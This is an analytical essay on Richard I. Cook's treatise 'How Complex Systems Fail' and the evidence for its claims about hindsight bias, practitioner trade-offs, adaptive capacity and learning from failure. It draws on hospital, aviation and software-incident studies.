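# Richard I. Cook on how practitioners create safety

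## Cook's treatise and the two jobs of the practitioner

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was an anesthesiologist and safety researcher who studied hazardous work, including surgery, aviation and the running of large computer services. He argued that such work usually goes well because of the people who do it. Three colleagues recount his career in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*. He began as a software engineer, earned a medical degree in 1986 and joined Ohio State University a year later to research operating-room incidents. There he began working with David Woods, who studied how people and machines handle difficult work together, and they collaborated for more than thirty years. Much of Cook's research concerned automation that gave clinicians extra work at the worst moments. He moved to the University of Chicago in the 1990s and to the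 KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm in 2012. Late in life he returned to software and founded the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs with the engineer John Allspaw.

Cook's best-known work, *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998), is a short treatise of eighteen numbered points, each a one-line statement with a paragraph of explanation. He first fitted them onto two pages of card stock. An early version carries copyright dates from 1998 to 2000, and Cook was still correcting misprints in 2018 but left the substance unchanged. He asserts the points without giving data. The treatise has only two footnotes and, in the 2000 version, a closing list of seven publications, all of which he wrote or co-wrote. Any evidence for the points has to come from those publications or from other people's work.

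Cook was writing against the view, supported by surveys, that human error causes most accidents. In *Operating at the Sharp End*, Cook and Woods (1994) cite surveys that attribute between 70 and 82 percent of anesthetic incidents to the human element, and aviation surveys that attribute more than 70 percent to crews. If people are the unreliable part, the obvious remedy is to give them less to do, through stricter rules and more automation.

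Practitioners, whom Cook also calls "operators", do the hands-on work of a hazardous system. Examples are nurses, pilots and on-call engineers. They work at the sharp end of an organisation, where people act directly on the hazardous process. Managers, designers, regulators and insurers are at the blunt end, and they decide what staff, equipment and rules practitioners have to work with.

### Why the error figures are suspect

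Almost everyone who judges a practitioner's conduct after an accident already knows how things turned out. People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Cook calls it the main obstacle to investigating accidents in point 8 of the treatise. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s and 1980s that the bias persists even when experimenters warn people about it and ask them to guard against it.

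Anesthesiologists are no exception. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 of them to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Cook and Woods report that the reviewers consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as acceptable when it was not, although the care was identical. Their chapter describes the milder outcomes as "neutral", which is not quite right, because every patient in the study was harmed and the comparison was between temporary and permanent injuries.

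Baron and Hershey (1988) found a similar effect with medical decisions and simple bets for money. Their subjects knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, and those who were asked agreed that the result should not count. The subjects still rated the thinking as better when the decision turned out well.

Both experiments show people judging a decision by its result, which is closely related to hindsight bias but not quite the same. The difference matters little for Cook's purpose, because the reviewers who produced the 70 to 82 percent knew the outcome, and that knowledge pushes them towards blame. Nobody can subtract this bias from the survey figures to find the true rate of error, and Cook and Woods do not try. They conclude that "human error" is a judgment people make afterwards, and that investigators should treat it as the starting point for their questions.

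### One action, two jobs

In point 9, Cook insists that practitioners constantly do two jobs at the same time. They run the system to get its product out, and they work to prevent accidents. For example, an anesthesiologist who finds a slight sign of heart disease before an operation can order more tests or go ahead. The tests cost money, delay the surgeon and will probably turn up nothing. Going ahead keeps the day's schedule intact but reduces the patient's margin of safety by an unknown amount. Either choice affects both how much surgery the hospital gets done and how likely the patient is to be harmed.

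According to point 11, the practitioner's organisation is generally ambiguous, "often intentionally", about how she should weigh production targets and costs against the risk of accidents. Cook and Woods take an example from the organisational researcher Larry Hirschhorn, who studied a nuclear power plant after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Management there ordered staff to follow written procedures to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so operators would be in the wrong whether they followed a bad procedure or departed from it. They coped by working covertly, "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said", as one of them put it. This is good evidence that the ambiguity exists and that practitioners at the sharp end have to work with it. It is weaker evidence for Cook's "often intentionally", since the managers at this plant seem to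 have believed in their policy.

The ambiguity cannot last, because somebody eventually has to do something with the patient or the reactor. Cook (2015) shortened point 11 to "Action resolves all dilemmas" in *A brief look at the New Look*, a one-page summary of his ideas on error and safety. Waiting also resolves a dilemma, because delaying an operation is a choice about risk.

Point 10 follows from this. Practitioners settle the trade-off without knowing how things will turn out, so Cook writes that all their actions are gambles, meaning acts with uncertain outcomes. People readily see this after an accident, when they call the gamble a poor one, but they seldom notice that successful outcomes also come from gambles.

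Cook and Woods describe a weekend when an anesthesiologist was in charge of three others, all still in training. Five emergency operations were waiting, one in a separate building. The surgeons complained that their patients were getting worse, and a nurse was pressing for her case to go first. The hospital was a major trauma centre and had to be able to start a large emergency operation at less than ten minutes' notice. The anesthesiologist assigned everyone, including herself, to the waiting patients, so for about an hour nobody was free to anesthetise a trauma victim or answer a cardiac arrest on the wards.

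Her reasons were sound as far as they went. The waiting cases were urgent, no trauma alert had come in, and it was still fairly early, while most trauma arrived late in the evening or in the small hours. Clearing the list now would also free her team for those hours. Trauma that needed immediate surgery came in once or twice a week, which is a chance of roughly 1 percent in any given hour if spread evenly over the week, and perhaps less at that time of day. But nobody could tell her what another hour's wait would do to a patient with a perforated bowel. Cook and Woods say that she could not have measured the odds accurately, and this rough estimate does not change that.

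No trauma case came, and the team finished all five operations. Many people at the hospital thought the evening was entirely ordinary. If an ambulance had arrived in that hour, the same decision would have looked like a clear breach of the policy that an anesthetist must always be free for trauma. But a reviewer could also have blamed her if she had kept one free and a waiting patient had died.

The last part of Cook's first claim is that outsiders see the practitioner as a producer in quiet times, and ask why the list is running late, but after an accident see only a defender who failed. The experiments on outcome knowledge support what he says about judgments after accidents. He has less evidence for the quiet times. Cook and Woods write that after a long run of success, people come to think a system is safe by design and forget the skill that keeps it safe. This is plausible, but they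 report no measurement of it.

### The operating point and its boundaries

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) offered a model to explain why a whole hospital can drift, week after week, towards riskier gambles that nobody has chosen. They adapted it from a diagram that Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, had published in 1997.

The possible ways of running a hospital on a given day are like an area on a map with boundaries on three sides. The hospital fails economically past the first boundary, and the staff have more work than they can do past the second. The third is the accident boundary, the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident happens. The operating point is the hospital's current position within these boundaries, and it moves constantly as patients arrive and beds fill.

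Managers want to save money, which pushes the operating point away from economic failure, and staff want a bearable workload, which pushes it away from overload. Together, these pressures move it towards the only side left, the accident boundary, even though nobody wants more risk. Safety campaigns can push it back, but Cook and Rasmussen think this is hard to keep up while everything appears to be going well.

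People would steer away from the accident boundary if they knew exactly where it was, but only an accident shows its position unambiguously. Organisations therefore settle on a marginal boundary some way short of it, which marks the edge of what they treat as acceptable operation. Cook identifies this boundary with the rules, policies and regulations in a 2015 companion sheet, *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*. Accidents are rare, but the operating point often crosses the marginal boundary. Each crossing is an incident, and people hurry to bring operations back.

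The marginal boundary can creep outwards. On a busy day staff go a little beyond it, nothing bad happens, and the hospital has treated more patients for the same money. They do it again, and after enough repetitions the people involved regard the new position as normal. The marginal boundary has then moved to include it. The accident boundary has not moved, so the space between the two has shrunk, though nobody decided to shrink it. Cook links this to the normalization of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in writing about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A well-publicised accident usually makes an organisation pull the marginal boundary back in one step, and then the creep can begin again.

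The risk of an accident depends on how close a system's operating point is to the accident boundary and on how suddenly that point moves. A system can run near the boundary for years if the point moves in small steps, but a jump may cause an accident even in a system that runs further away. Cook and Rasmussen were most interested in what causes the jumps. They thought a hospital with every bed full was in a state similar to "going solid," which is nuclear-power slang for a boiler filling completely with water. The boiler then has no steam left to absorb changes in pressure, so it suddenly behaves differently and becomes hard to control.

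Their main example comes from a large American hospital. Surgeons had nearly finished a routine operation on patient A when a nurse telephoned the recovery room to say the patient was coming. The recovery room had no space. Patient B was in one of its places because intensive care, where B should have gone straight from surgery, had no bed. Patient C was in the intensive care bed and was well enough for an ordinary ward, but patient D had the ward bed. D was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to come with a car. So patient A could not leave the operating room because patient D, several departments away, was still waiting for a lift home.

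In a hospital with a few empty beds, D's relative being late would have been a small nuisance on one ward. Spare beds act as buffers that let each unit absorb its own delays, an arrangement engineers call loosely coupled. Once the beds were full, the units were tightly coupled, and a delay anywhere could hold up work everywhere else. This lasted about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each expected admission from surgery with an expected discharge and coordinated their timing. Senior managers began deciding about individual beds and when individual operations could start, and the hospital created a new nursing post just to manage beds. Some practitioners in saturated hospitals hide beds, which helps their own unit but keeps the whole hospital full.

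Nobody in the chain from A to D did anything that looks reckless. The staff who began A's operation were counting on a place in recovery being free when they finished, and on most days one would be. In another case that Cook and Rasmussen describe, a team had already anesthetised a patient when it learned that the intensive care bed it expected to use would not come free, because the patient in it had got worse. The team called off the operation. Starting before the bed was available had become routine there, which looks very much like a marginal boundary that had crept. Going solid also pays financially as long as no accident happens, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

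The model explains how sensible people can make a hospital more dangerous by small steps, but it is harder to assess as a scientific claim. Nobody has a scale for plotting a hospital's operating point, and since only accidents show where the accident boundary is, one cannot say beforehand how close a hospital is to it. Cook and Rasmussen mention no injury during the five weeks, but the model would have fitted an accident then too. They give no accident rates for solid and ordinary periods. They base their statement that going solid makes accidents more likely on reasoning about coupling, and they say that there are few research results in this area and that someone needs to devise measures.

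### Do gambles excuse negligence?

A hospital lawyer could quote point 10, that every action is a gamble, to defend a surgeon who didn't bother to check which patient was on the table. The treatise gives some grounds for this worry, since Cook mentions "deliberate willful disregard" of danger only as something that practitioners' conduct resembles in hindsight, and doesn't add that practitioners sometimes do willfully disregard danger.

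Part of the objection wrongly assumes that if every act is a gamble, none can be foolish. Cook calls an act a gamble because its outcome was uncertain, and some gambles are still much better than others. A bet can be foolish even if it wins, but sensible bets can also lose, so Cook rules out using a loss to prove that a bet was foolish. He would also reject the usual shortcut of saying that practitioners should always have taken the safest course. The safest anesthetic, Cook and Woods remark, is the one nobody gives. Woods and Cook (1998), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, add that when an organisation treats safety as sacred, its staff keep making trade-offs but stop talking about them, so nobody learns anything.

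Telling good gambles from bad therefore requires some other method, which the treatise does not provide but the 1994 chapter does. Cook and Woods distinguish outcome failures, such as a heart attack after surgery, from process defects, which are departures from a standard for how to solve the problem. Insufficient monitoring is a process defect whether or not the patient suffers. A defect often does no harm, because someone catches it or because it is not enough to cause harm alone. Patients also sometimes die despite nearly flawless care.

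A standard for judging practitioners' decisions is hard to find. Complete models of the right way to proceed exist for games but hardly ever for anesthesia. Written rules are often too vague to judge anyone by, and some are so impractical that unions can bring work almost to a halt by obeying all of them. Cook and Woods prefer the "neutral observer criterion". Investigators show practitioners with the same kind of expertise the case as it stood at each moment, without the ending, and the observers say what they think is going on and what they might do. If what the original practitioner did falls within the range the observers find plausible, it was a reasonable gamble, however it ended. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, similarly advises hiding the outcome and having an independent panel assess the process of care.

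That does answer the lawyer. The surgeon who skipped the identity check would fail the test even if the right patient happened to be on the table. The test would also spread blame more evenly between lucky and unlucky practitioners who had done the same thing.

But Cook's own model implies a weakness in the test. Neutral observers judge by what competent colleagues would do. If the marginal boundary has crept, those colleagues' standards have crept with it, and they will find the dangerous practice plausible. The weekend anesthesiologist would very likely pass, since many at her hospital regarded such evenings as typical. Passing would not show whether her gamble was sound or the whole hospital had got used to a bad one. Observers from elsewhere would help unless the whole profession shared the habit.

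*A Tale of Two Stories*, a workshop report that Cook and Woods (1998) wrote with Charlotte Miller of the National Patient Safety Foundation, describes a harder case. A surgeon in Florida had amputated the wrong leg, and the state revoked his licence to "send a message". The report treats this as a typical "first story", in which the inquiry ends once investigators find a culprit. The "second story" starts from the symmetry of the human body, which makes operating on the wrong side a well-known risk. Hospitals have several defences against it, and in this case all of them failed. An investigator ought to ask why, because the answer would protect other surgeons' patients.

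After the workshop, reports emerged that the same surgeon had been involved in operating on the wrong patient. The authors added a note about this, saying they could see "glimmers" of a second story there as well. Perhaps they were right, since a surgeon who works where checks are weak will be exposed to both kinds of accident. But a careless surgeon would have the same record, and two events are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require figures on how often surgeons with similar caseloads, in hospitals with similar defences, have accidents of this kind, and the report contains none. Cook also does not say when an investigator who has looked hard at the system may fairly conclude that one person should stop operating.

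## Safety as something people make from moment to moment

Cook's second claim is about practitioners' work on days when nothing goes wrong, which investigators see less often. He writes in point 17 of his treatise that people "continuously create safety", mostly in the course of ordinary work, by adapting to changing conditions.

Point 16 seems to contradict this. Cook calls safety an emergent property there, one that arises from how the parts of a system work together, and says it "does not reside in a person, device or department". If safety is not in people, it sounds odd to say that they make it.

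People can create safety even though it is not located in them. Suppose a doctor moves a recovering patient out of intensive care to free a bed for someone sicker. The move is safe if the ordinary ward has a nurse free to watch the patient and dangerous if it doesn't, so the safety can't lie in the doctor or the decision alone. Conditions also change during the night, and when a patient gets worse or a colleague goes home ill, the hospital stays safe only if somebody changes the plan. Beds and monitors can't do that, which is why Cook calls practitioners the adaptable element of the system in point 12.

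Cook thought safety also depends on a system's design, although point 17 sounds as if it comes only from people. According to point 3, built-in safety features block most failures early, and practitioners usually block the ones that get through.

Point 12 lists four kinds of adaptation without examples. Practitioners may restructure the system so that its vulnerable parts are less exposed. For example, an engineer who distrusts a new database might send it only a little of the traffic. Practitioners may also concentrate critical resources where they expect high demand, as the weekend anesthesiologist did when she cleared her list early so that her team would be free for the small hours. They also prepare ways to retreat or recover. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019), a talk on NASA's interviews with pilots and air traffic controllers,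 gives the example of planning to abandon a landing if the aircraft ahead is slow to leave the runway. Finally, practitioners set up ways to detect changes in performance early, so that they can cut back gradually. A charge nurse on a busy day might check the recovery room every half hour and delay the next operation while there is still time.

Cook says that practitioners often adapt by choosing a well-rehearsed routine, and only sometimes by inventing something new. Counting such choices as adaptation makes it easy to believe that people adapt constantly, but harder to say what working without adapting would look like.

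### Bridging gaps in care

Cook had described this kind of work in hospitals. *Gaps in the continuity of care and progress on patient safety* (Cook, Render and Woods, 2000) defines a gap as a discontinuity in care, such as a loss of information or an interruption in treatment. Gaps occur when one shift hands over to the next, or when staff transfer a patient to a rehabilitation hospital without passing on everything they know about him. They can even occur within one person's work, because a nurse with two patients has to leave one to attend to the other.

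Cook and colleagues point out that gaps are just as much a part of care that goes well as of care that ends in an accident, so the many gaps that analysts usually find after an accident do not by themselves explain it. Gaps rarely lead to accidents because practitioners anticipate, notice and bridge them. A nurse bridges a gap, for example, when she stops on her way out to say which patient she is uneasy about. Cook and colleagues therefore want hospitals to support this ability, and they reject the usual advice to isolate the system from unreliable humans.

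They also say that bridging is so much a part of the job that neither outsiders nor practitioners recognise it as a separate activity. That would explain why practitioners get so little credit for it, but it also makes the claim hard to test, because gaps that people bridge without noticing are hard to count. They concede that little is known about how practitioners find and bridge new gaps when a system changes, which is what a hospital would most want to know before replacing its record system.

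### Adaptive capacity and the New Relic volunteers

An adaptation is a change somebody makes to meet a particular condition. Adaptive capacity is the potential to make such changes, and it has to exist before anyone needs it. When an on-call engineer reroutes traffic around a failed server at three in the morning, the rerouting is an adaptation, and the arrangement that had a competent engineer on call is adaptive capacity. The treatise does not use the term "adaptive capacity", which comes from resilience engineering, a field that emerged in the early 2000s and tries to strengthen people's ability to keep complex systems working.

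Cook studied a case of people making safety from moment to moment near the end of his life. Cook and Long (2021), in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response*, describe how a software company found extra experts for its worst breakdowns. Cook and Allspaw (2021), writing with Beth Long, retell the case for engineers in *On adaptive capacity in incident response*. Neither paper names the company, but it was almost certainly New Relic, which sells software for monitoring other software. Adaptive Capacity Labs lists Long as the leader of New Relic's work with the research consortium behind the study.

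Each development team at the company had an engineer on call for failures in its part of the system. This stopped working when a run of complicated, overlapping incidents wore the responders out. Eight experienced engineers and engineering managers from different teams then set up a second rota themselves. Each took one week in eight, and anyone in the company could call in whoever was on duty if an incident dragged on or affected many customers. The volunteers met weekly to review recent incidents and adjust the scheme.

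The volunteers' own teams had to do the same amount of work with less of the volunteers' time. A team of five that loses one engineer for one week in eight loses at most 2.5 percent of its working time. The volunteers planned easier, interruptible work for their weeks on duty, which was wise, because they ended up following nearly every incident in case somebody called.

Cook and Allspaw report that the company resolved some incidents faster and that the first responders were less anxious because they knew an expert would come. Other senior engineers could continue their own work during a serious incident, when previously many would have stopped to help.

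Responders often called the expert late or not at all, either because they were absorbed in the problem or too sure they could solve it. One volunteer wrote a program that tracked open incidents and paged the expert automatically once an incident was long or severe enough. Volunteers also began to drop out, so the rest were on duty more often. The company, which had given the scheme little formal support until then, began to train apprentices and pay volunteers extra. It also excused volunteers from their own teams' rotas and limited how long they served.

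The case shows that adaptive capacity ran down through use and people had to rebuild it, but it is much weaker evidence that the scheme made the company's service more reliable. Cook and Allspaw give no figures for how much faster the engineers resolved incidents, and the company had no comparison group. Long had worked with the people she was describing, and Cook and Allspaw had a consultancy that advised companies on such matters. Cook and Long propose that one can recognise a resilient system by whether its units can borrow adaptive capacity from one another. A test of this would also have to include companies that borrowed and failed anyway, or that coped without borrowing. Cook and Long expect such sharing to work only where incidents are neither too rare nor too frequent, last minutes to hours, and vary in severity.

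### NASA's estimate for airline pilots

Airlines keep far better records than hospitals, and NASA researchers used them to quantify how much pilots contribute to safety. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that a common case for replacing pilots ignores everything they do on flights that land safely. Uber, for instance, argued in 2016 that air taxi operators should move to full autonomy as fast as possible because pilot error is a leading cause of deaths.

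The estimate starts with 244 million commercial jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, of which 388 ended in accidents. Human error is implicated in up to 80 percent of accidents, or about 310 of these. Pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
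| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 flights on which pilots managed a malfunction for every accident involving human error.

The accident figures are accurate enough. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2017) lists 388 accidents for the decade, although its table of accident rates has 245.4 million departures, which would raise the ratio to about 158,000. Only 62 of the accidents were fatal. Many of the others were hard landings or collapsed landing gear, and in one, a towed aircraft hit another that was waiting to taxi. The 80 percent is the top of a range of 70 to 80 percent for civil and military aviation in general, and nobody calculated it from these 388 accidents. Using 70 percent would raise the ratio to about 180,000. Cook also distrusted this kind of figure, because investigators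 who already knew the outcome decided what counted as error.

The 20 percent figure comes from *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), by a working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and the industry. The group used trained observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights and reports that malfunctions were "a threat" on 20 percent of them. NASA writes that pilots "intervene" on these flights. The change of wording is defensible, since the group also says that crews have to deal with malfunctions, but dealing with one may mean no more than reading a checklist and flying on.

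Holbrook calls the calculation a thought experiment. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for a pilots' union magazine, describes it similarly but concludes that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for each human error that contributed to an accident. BALPA, the British pilots' union, repeats the number to argue against removing pilots from the flight deck. Readers could easily conclude that pilots save 157,000 flights for every one they lose.

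The ratio does not show that, because most of those flights would probably have landed safely whatever the crew did about the malfunction. When an aircraft nears the runway too fast or too high, the standard defence is to abandon the landing and go around. In the working group's own data on landings, crews did so in only 3 percent of such unstable approaches. The other 97 percent landed safely, although about a tenth of the unstable approaches ended outside some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Counting each go-around as an accident averted would therefore greatly overstate how many accidents crews prevented.

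Pilots prevent more accidents by managing malfunctions than human error contributes to if at least one in 157,000 of these flights would otherwise have ended in an accident. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it is very likely higher than that. If it were one in 10,000, pilots would have prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, or roughly 16 for every accident involving error.

The table also leaves out errors on flights that landed safely and how pilots handled bad weather, which the observers recorded on almost 60 percent of flights. Including the errors would make pilots look worse, and including their handling of the weather would make them look better. The table doesn't reflect skill during accidents either. In January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power in both engines just before landing at Heathrow, a situation no crew had faced before. The pilots kept the wings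 level until the aircraft hit the ground, but the flight is counted only as an accident.

Holbrook and colleagues came closer to finding averted events with a smaller study. They took records from 1,000 flights, half of which had exceeded a speed limit at 1,000 feet. They used an algorithm to identify conditions that tended to come before the excess speed, then looked for the same conditions in the flights that had stayed within the limit. In some of those, the pilot had reset the speed or slowed the descent in time. The researchers still can't be sure what would have happened if the pilots hadn't acted, and exceeding a speed limit is far from crashing, but the study at least compares flights that showed the same warning signs.

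There is good evidence that people in aviation adapt constantly. According to the working group, only one flight in ten follows the plan the crew originally entered in the flight computer. In a NASA survey of tower controllers, 75 percent said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that their procedures did not specify. Holbrook and colleagues also cite a study of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which 12.4 percent fully kept to the altitudes and routes of the published arrival procedures. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms, but the flight tracks do not show why crews deviated.

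### Should safety depend on adaptation?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has been the best-known critic of this way of thinking. In *Safety III* (2020), she criticizes the Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel, whose ideas NASA's team draws on and who is close to Cook on this point. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which tries to make as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", which tries to make as many things as possible go right by supporting the way people adjust their work. Leveson answers that his Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She emphasizes designing systems so that their hazards stay under control. According to *Safe by design?* (2020), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity by an attendee of her workshop, Leveson thinks depending on human adaptation is itself dangerous because it means the designers have not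 done their job.

One of NASA's own examples supports her. Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, quotes an incident report about an Airbus that wrongly began descending below 24,000 feet. The crew, who were discussing a possible runway change, stopped the descent 400 feet lower. According to the report, this happened daily on that arrival route, and the airline had sent its crews instructions for coping with it. Holbrook uses the case to show how much pilots do well. But the report also includes a request for a software change, and it is hard to see why pilots should have to catch the same fault every day.

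The history of air safety also supports Leveson's view. In 1998 a joint US government and industry team set out to cut the country's commercial aviation fatality rate by 80 percent, and it reported a fall of 83 percent by 2007. The FAA working group attributes the safety of modern flying to more reliable engines, collision and terrain warnings, and better procedures and training, as well as to pilots who adapted to new technology. Pilots were already adapting in 1998, so adaptation alone can't explain the improvement.

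Resilience engineers reply that designers can never foresee everything, so people will always have to adapt. The working group gives them some support, since it found failures for which the crew had no checklist. Manufacturers also find it increasingly hard to test every combination of faults as aircraft systems become more interconnected. The 777's crew could not have waited for a better design. But this reply defends adaptation only to surprises, which don't include faults that happen every day.

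Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who study how organisations learn, watched hospital nurses at work for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). They found many such everyday faults, including missing supplies, missing information and broken equipment. The nurses usually worked around the problem, such as by fetching what they needed from another ward, and did nothing about its cause. The patient got what he needed, but the managers who could have fixed the cause never heard of it, and the next nurse met the same problem.

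The better the nurses cope, the less reason a manager has to change anything, which makes it hard to treat skilful adaptation as a sign of a healthy system. It would be unfair to blame the nurses, who had patients waiting and little time to chase a supply problem. Pilots and controllers told NASA's researchers that they, too, seldom report their adaptations, because everyone regards coping with routine disturbances as part of the job. An organisation could ask about these adaptations and act on the answers, as the New Relic volunteers did at their weekly meetings.

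Cook knew that adapting can do harm. He and Rasmussen describe how staff in full hospitals hid beds, which prolonged the shortage for everyone. Some put off new patients by saying that an empty bed was still being cleaned. Others overstated how ill their patients were so that their unit would get more nurses. A practitioner might also keep a patient in intensive care after he was well enough to leave, so that the bed would go to a particular patient coming out of surgery. Cook and Rasmussen did not count how often this happened or how many days it added to the shortage.

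Keeping back a bed for a patient who will need it also fits point 12, because it concentrates a critical resource where someone expects high demand. So an action can be a skilful adaptation in Cook's sense and still leave the hospital as a whole less safe, which he does not mention in point 17. The New Relic engineers were short of experts much as the hospital was short of beds, but they shared theirs openly, and each team knew it would lose its engineer for about one week in eight. A hospital unit that admits to having a free bed, however, may not get one back when its own patient needs it.

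## Why work without failure requires experience with failure

Practitioners adapt well only if they can tell which changes bring an accident closer. Cook's third claim, about how they learn this, is in point 18, the last in the treatise, "Failure free operations require experience with failure". He writes that systems are likely to perform more robustly when operators can discern the "edge of the envelope", the region where performance starts to get worse, becomes hard to predict or is difficult to recover.

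Cook wants practitioners to be calibrated, meaning that their sense of the hazard and of how their own actions affect it should match the facts. When a well-calibrated anesthesiologist thinks a patient can tolerate ten more minutes of low blood pressure, she is usually right, and she also knows roughly how much a given dose will raise the pressure.

Cook does not set out his argument in steps, but it seems to be that practitioners need contact with failure because they have to know roughly where a system's limits are to keep it within them. They can't look the limits up, because only an accident shows exactly where the accident boundary lies, and because the hidden faults in a system keep changing (point 4). But performance often deteriorates visibly before an accident, and people who have seen this happen learn to recognise it.

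In point 13, Cook explains that this need never ends because experts leave and technology changes, so every system contains some people who are still learning. Experts are scarce, and they are needed both to do today's hardest work and to develop future experts. A hospital wants its best anesthesiologist on the most difficult case, but a trainee who never takes part in such cases will be no readier for them next year. Cook does not say how to balance these two demands.

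The last step in the argument is the weakest. Even if contact with failure teaches people where the limits are, other things might teach them too. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a pipe will burst without having seen one burst. Cook uses "require" in his heading, but in his explanation he claims only that better performance is "likely" where operators can discern the edge, which is easier to defend.

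### What counts as experience

"Experience with failure" could mean suffering accidents, recovering from small failures, or studying and simulating failure. Cook's text best supports the second. The edge begins where performance starts to decline, usually well short of an accident, and Cook says in point 5 that complex systems always run with some parts broken, so ordinary work offers plenty of practice. He also writes of "providing" operators with calibrated views of the hazards, which could include teaching and simulation. He never recommends accidents, and he argues in point 15 that the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice because the pattern of hidden faults will have changed, so one accident may not prepare operators well for the next.

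In 1992, Cook studied a small failure that people had recovered from. A computerised infusion device in an operating room kept delivering a drug while it appeared to be switched off. By the time Cook's team arrived, the anesthesia team had acted and the drug was running into a garbage can. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, Cook spent the next 48 hours building an apparatus to show what the device was doing internally, and this work exposed many faults in the device's design.

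It is not always obvious what can be learned about a system from such an event. Woods and Cook call incidents ambiguous in *Incidents*, a chapter of the first book on resilience engineering. Disruptions give information about the limits of a system's adaptive capacity and how the system behaves near them, and Woods and Cook want organisations to use this information to notice when that capacity is falling. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) defined a brittle system as one whose performance drops rapidly or collapses once events push it past its boundary. A system that isn't brittle can stretch beyond its boundary by finding new resources and changing its priorities, as emergency rooms do after a mass-casualty event.

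The hospital that ran out of beds looked resilient because its staff kept surgery going for five weeks, but it also looked brittle because one patient's late lift home could delay an operation. Anyone reviewing the incident would have to ask whether the staff coped and how much more disruption they could have absorbed.

Cook also found a way to give people experience of an accident without harming anyone. His role-play, the New Arctic Air Crash, starts 24 hours after a major air accident and uses the findings of an official investigation into a real crash in Canada. He ran it with staff from every clinical area and every level of management in Ohio's hospitals for military veterans. Participants took roles in investigating how the crash had happened. At first it looked like obvious human error, but as more information came out, they found that various pressures had trapped the crew in a dilemma.

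Cook's colleagues call the exercise a powerful tool, though they report no measurements of what it changed. It probably teaches people to be slower to blame a crew, but a nurse can't learn from it how close her own ward is to failure, which is the calibration Cook calls for in point 18.

### Rocket launches and heart surgery

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports their estimate that organisations still had 89 percent of the knowledge gained from failures a year later, but only 34 percent of that gained from successes. Madsen and Desai inferred these percentages from later launch results and did not test what anyone knew.

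A failed launch usually brings an inquiry, so Madsen and Desai's study can't separate the effect of suffering a failure from the effect of studying it, which weakens its apparent support for Cook. There is also a problem with a statistical method common in this field, which tries to predict each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method tends to produce evidence of learning even in random data, and lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it.

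Suppose each of 1,000 launches has a 1 percent chance of failing, whatever happened before. Dividing the record into stretches with the same number of earlier failures makes every complete stretch a run of successes that ends in a failure, so successes seem to lead to failure. A new run of successes begins after each failure, so failure seems to lead to improvement. The usual test of statistical significance is also unreliable for running totals like these, so the illusion often looks like a firm result.

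The same article applies the method to American liver transplants. The method shows apparent learning from patients' deaths, but only about half as much as it shows in random data made to resemble the transplant records. A better test is whether a death within a day of surgery changes the risk for the next patient at the same centre. In 111,719 transplants between 1989 and 2011, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 70 percent higher after such a death, though the estimate is imprecise. Earlier deaths among the previous ten patients made no clear difference. This test would miss slow learning, because ten transplants took about three months on average and a centre might need a year to change how it works. The launch result may still be right, as the article notes, but it is much less certain than it looks.

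Individual surgeons may even get worse after their own failures. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, by KC, Staats and Gino, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they adopted a way of doing bypass operations without stopping the heart. The researchers studied 6,516 operations and counted a death in hospital as a failure. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's own past failures was associated with a 76 percent decline in performance, while the same increase in past successes was associated with a 46 percent improvement. The same increase in failures by colleagues at the same hospital was associated with a 37.5 percent improvement, but the evidence for this was weaker than researchers normally accept.

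KC and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on lack of effort or skill, so they study only other people's failures. The researchers did not measure what the surgeons thought or knew about each other's cases. They also used running totals, but the illusion described above makes a person's own failures look helpful, so it is unlikely to have made them look harmful here. However, a surgeon whose patients or working conditions were getting worse would show the same pattern. KC and colleagues found no link between surgeons' past failures and their patients' measured risk before surgery, but acknowledge that they could not rule out changes missing from their data.

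In *Giving up learning from failures?*, Lee and Park (2024) found that among 307 Californian heart surgeons who worked between 2003 and 2018, performance improved with the first failures, then levelled off and finally declined. The decline came later for surgeons with elite training or certified expertise.

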